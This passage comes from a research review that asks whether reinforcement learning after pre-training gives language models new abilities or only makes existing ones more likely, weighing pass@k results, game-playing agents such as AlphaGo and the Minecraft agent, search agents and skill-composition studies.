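| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was nearly three times as reliable, but it could no longer solve about 43 of the 821 problems within 256 attempts. AlphaGo's two policy networks show a similar pattern. The RL network played better without search, but the clone was more useful for guiding a search that could examine many moves.

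The two models also solve mostly the same problems. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Of the six problems they could judge for each model, they found at least one valid solution to five from the base model and to four from the RL model.

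They also raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, so a lack of randomness explains only part of the gap.

The narrowing does not always occur, however. When the team compared six RL algorithms, three scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on the same 821 problems, and all six did on an easier set. The evidence that RL added little at large k is stronger than the evidence that it always lowers the score.

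The amount of practice may matter too. Judging by the reported batch sizes, the 450 steps gave the model about 230 attempts at each training problem. It would have found a solution to only about 2% of the problems where each attempt had a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. OpenAI's Minecraft agent played 1.4 million games toward one goal, enough for about 140 successes at the same rate. But a language model can carry a method from one problem to another, so attempts per problem understate its practice.

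In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize. The features that RL strengthened most were related to arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and the start of a new reasoning step.

RL raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. Adding the strengthened features directly to the original model's activity, without RL, raised it to 19.2%. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored format, so much of the early gain came from putting answers in a form the grader could read.

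In a separate test, Du and colleagues found 29 grade-school problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but that its RL version got right. With 64 sampled attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Because it was already right in 23.5% of single attempts on average, the result is a clear case of sharpening, but provides little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

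### Learning to combine skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues controlled what the models knew before RL. The models had to predict what a function does to a string of characters. They first learned individual functions, such as f and g, without seeing the combination f(g(x)). According to Qu, RL then taught them to combine the functions, and they transferred this ability to new settings. A Minecraft agent is in a similar situation if it can perform each step toward a pickaxe but has never completed the sequence.

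*Select and Improve* (2026) tested RL on chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the model had seen worked examples of two-part chains, RL extended its ability to chains of three to five parts. Without such examples, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve the separate parts. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

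Differences in coverage may explain why RL taught composition in some experiments and failed in others. In Qu's experiments, the one model that learned to combine operations without worked examples of combinations had already solved a few training problems by chance. Models in the other successful experiments may have had similar early successes that models in the failed experiments lacked.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models that practice two mathematical skills separately can then combine them. RL brought models to good accuracy on each skill, often above 69%, but they usually failed on problems that required both, and stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may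 not prepare a model for combined tasks. These results are weaker evidence against Yuan and colleagues than they first appear, because a model that never attempts a combined problem gets no reward for combining skills.

Perhaps the cleanest evidence that RL can teach a model new skills comes from *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, because the model's pre-training data was fully known. The model learned to rewrite strings of symbols by simple rules, and was then trained with RL that rewarded only correct final answers. After RL, it solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Those rare successes mean that RL still had some existing ability to build on. Training only on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but then progress stalled.

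### Longer training and earlier training

A short RL run may not have time to teach much. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Du and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction. When they restarted a run that had apparently leveled off and continued it for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with formatting ignored. About 86% of the total increase in feature strength had occurred in the first 50 steps, so changes in format came first and better reasoning later. They did not report whether the original model could already solve the extra problems when given many attempts at each (large k).

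In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when RL begins. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to copies saved along the way. On the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%. It also raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. When SFT came first, RL raised accuracy on single attempts but slightly reduced the share solved within 32.

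Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening results largely from the SFT stage. The model has already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so it has less left to discover during RL. But in their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues applied RL to base models without SFT and still found that the base models caught up with the RL-trained ones. The two results may differ because 32 attempts are too few for a base model to catch up, or because a model that has seen only 4 billion tokens has much more left to learn.

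RL started early in pre-training was also less dependable. Some runs started between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and early RL worked less well on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training increased the gain from RL by more than making the model four times larger did. This fits the game results, since demonstrations supply the successes that RL reinforces.

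Among methods that used one worked solution per problem, averaging an RL update with an SFT update at every step solved the most problems within 32 attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy was lower than that of RL or SFT alone. The method resembles the training of the NetHack agents that kept imitating AutoAscend during RL.

### Models that search for information

A model may learn more from RL when it interacts with something outside itself. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, describes agents that answer questions by searching collections of documents. After three rounds of RL on biomedical questions, an agent's average score on one attempt matched the base model's best score in eight attempts, and its best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16.

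Databricks takes this to mean that the agent, with two attempts, solves problems that the base model cannot solve with 16. Average scores don't establish that, because the agent may have written better answers to the same questions. The comparison also ends at 16 attempts, before the base models that Yue and colleagues tested usually caught up.

Databricks also tracked individual questions. After one round of RL, the agent solved 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16, succeeding in some but not all of its own 16 attempts. The agent had not practiced on these questions, so it had learned something general. But a model that solves a question 5% of the time still has a 44% chance of failing it 16 times in a row. The base model would probably have solved some of the 37.2% if it had tried again, and giving it another 16 attempts would show how many.

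In a further experiment on a different set of search questions, most of the improvement came from better summaries rather than better searches. The agent writes a summary when its record of past searches grows too long, then continues from that summary. The base model scored 44% when it did both the searching and the summarizing. The score rose to 54% when the trained agent wrote the summaries and the base model searched, and to 46% when they swapped roles. When the trained agent did both, it scored 57%.

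Zhai and colleagues tested the same idea with PASS@(k,T), a measure designed for such agents. It extends pass@k by limiting each attempt to T rounds of interaction, which in this case are searches. For a given T, they call it an efficiency improvement when both models can solve a problem but the RL model is more likely to solve it in a single attempt, and a capability expansion when only the RL model can solve it.

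The depth T matters because more attempts can't always replace a longer attempt. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent has to find the director's name and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't use the first result to choose a second query, however many attempts it gets.

Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 search questions, once with RL and once by imitating expert solutions. They then tested both versions and the original on three sets of 100 problems. Comparison questions need two independent searches, and bridge questions need two in sequence, as in the film example. The mathematics problems involved no searching and served as a control. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches where searching was possible:

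| Problems | Original model | Imitation | RL | Gained and lost through RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On bridge questions, the original model scored 36.3% with one attempt and the RL model scored 33.5%. The RL model overtook it at around four attempts and was 4 points ahead with 64 attempts. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues call it a genuine expansion of capability.

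The numbers are too small to firmly support that conclusion. If each of the six bridge questions whose outcome changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. The imitation-trained model gained five mathematics problems and lost none, though its training contained no mathematics, which suggests that differences of this size can arise for incidental reasons. RL also left single-attempt accuracy slightly lower, which is odd because it rewards success on single attempts. A model that fails all 64 attempts at a question could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%.

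The contrast between RL and imitation is more convincing. Nine bridge questions were solvable only by the RL model and one only by the imitation model. Chance would produce such a split about 2% of the time. Imitation had narrowed the model's behavior. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation model used an average of 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the RL model.

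Additional searches did not explain the RL model's lead, since both it and the original model stopped benefiting noticeably after two. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL shifted probability toward strategies the original model already had, especially those whose results it could turn into a correct answer. This shift counts as sharpening under this report's definitions, even if it made a few questions solvable within 64 attempts for the first time.

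### What the word "RL" leaves open

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation, which makes behavior within a model's practical reach more likely, from creation, which extends that reach. They argue that the name of the training method does not determine which one occurs. SFT can extend a model's reach if its examples come from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found, for example, that a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k they tested.

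Li and Liu's argument starts from RL with a KL penalty. If β is the size of the penalty, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β),

where R is the reward for answer y to question x. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the base model gives the correct answer 0.1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies its odds by about 22,000, which makes it the model's answer 96% of the time. A huge improvement in accuracy can thus come entirely from reweighting.

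An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance would still be rare after the same adjustment, at about 0.002%. Halving β would in theory raise its probability to 33%. In practice, training could reach that level only if the model happened to produce the answer, so the number of attempts often limits learning more than the penalty does.

Li and Liu say RL can reach such behavior only when combined with something that changes which attempts the model makes, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools or interaction with an environment. The game results largely support this. In StarCraft II, RL without new play added little to a tuned behavioral clone. In Minecraft, rewards for each item let the agent learn the steps one at a time.

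The effects of interaction and RL are harder to separate when the RL method itself requires interaction. AlphaGo's policy network improved through self-play and a reward for winning, with no search during training. It was trained with REINFORCE, which needs the agent's own games, so crediting the self-play instead of the RL would make little sense.

### How well the game comparisons fit

Yue and colleagues contrast their results with RL in Go and Atari games, where they say agents can keep improving without an explicit upper bound. Their examples are AlphaGo Zero and DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen image. Du and colleagues mention DQN and the original AlphaGo as landmark successes of RL. Whether such examples bear on the dispute depends on how the agent started and what its starting policy could do:

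| Agent | Began with imitation | Coverage before RL |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No clone to test |
| DQN | No | No clone to test |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Known only from win rates and an estimate for move 37 |
| AlphaStar | Yes | Known only from ratings |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent | Yes | Tested in up to 2,500 games |

AlphaGo Zero and DQN show that RL can build great skill from almost nothing. Neither agent was first trained by imitation, so these results can't show whether RL takes an agent trained by imitation beyond what it could already do. AlphaGo Zero also used tree search to find better moves for its network to copy, and ordinary RL on language models has no such search.

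Yue and colleagues acknowledge the first of these differences. They suggest that language models need pre-training because they have far too many possible outputs to explore from scratch, but that pre-training then limits what RL explores. Almost any answer that differs from the base model's usual answers is nonsense and gets no reward, so RL keeps returning to familiar solutions.

AlphaStar and OpenAI's Minecraft agent are better tests of this explanation than AlphaGo Zero, because they faced the same difficulty. StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ options per action and 1,600 decisions in a ten-minute game, which makes around 10⁴²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has around 10⁵²⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. Both agents needed a clone to get started, then went well beyond their clone's normal performance. The Minecraft agent made diamond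 pickaxes, although its clone had made no pickaxe of any kind in 1,000 games.

Starting from imitation therefore does not by itself limit RL to what the clone could do in a large but practical number of attempts. The Minecraft agent had advantages that Yue and colleagues' language models lacked, including a reward for each step and far more practice at a single task. Its KL penalty also protected skills it was not yet using. In the mathematics experiments, a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced success within 128 attempts, so the penalty may not benefit language models in the same way.

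Yue and colleagues see richer interaction as one way forward. They connect it with the "era of experience", in which agents learn from continuing interaction with an environment instead of from a single verdict on each answer. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton. In StarCraft II and Pokémon, agents improved much more with newly generated games than with rewards on old human games alone, which supports the value of new experience. But neither comparison shows that the new games taught skills that a clone could not have shown in many attempts.

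Move 37 is weak evidence that RL alone can go beyond human knowledge, because search helped AlphaGo choose it. This is true even though the move, at odds of 1 in 10,000, would usually count as new in a test with 256 attempts. Similarly, the AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026 go beyond anything in the human record, but we cannot tell from them how much pre-training, RL and search each contributed.

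### Language models trained on games

Training language models on games could connect the two bodies of evidence directly. *ChessArena* (2025) describes a training sequence much like AlphaGo's. Two models with 8 billion parameters learned through SFT, first from conversations about chess and then from selected games played on the ChessArena platform. They then trained with GRPO. Comparing the models before and after GRPO would isolate what RL added, as the same comparison did for AlphaGo's policy networks.

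RL on chess can also fail badly. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) prints an answer that Llama 3.1 8B gave after RL with sparse rewards. It starts with something like a comment on a position but soon breaks down into unrelated words mixed with a few chess terms and squares. One answer does not show how common this was, but the breakdown resembles the collapse of the NetHack clone under plain fine-tuning.

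Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree to see which smaller calculations the model reused. After RL, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had practiced on, including some that required tree shapes it had not seen in training.

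The model learned solutions that split the calculation into two equal parts, such as (a + b) × (c − d), much sooner than deeply nested ones. It remained unreliable at solutions with most of the calculation on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). Puzzle length alone would not explain this difference, since both examples use four numbers. Park and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model to reuse smaller calculations in new arrangements. The results are good evidence that the model generalized beyond the training puzzles, but whether the arrangements were new to it depends on how often it could produce them before RL.
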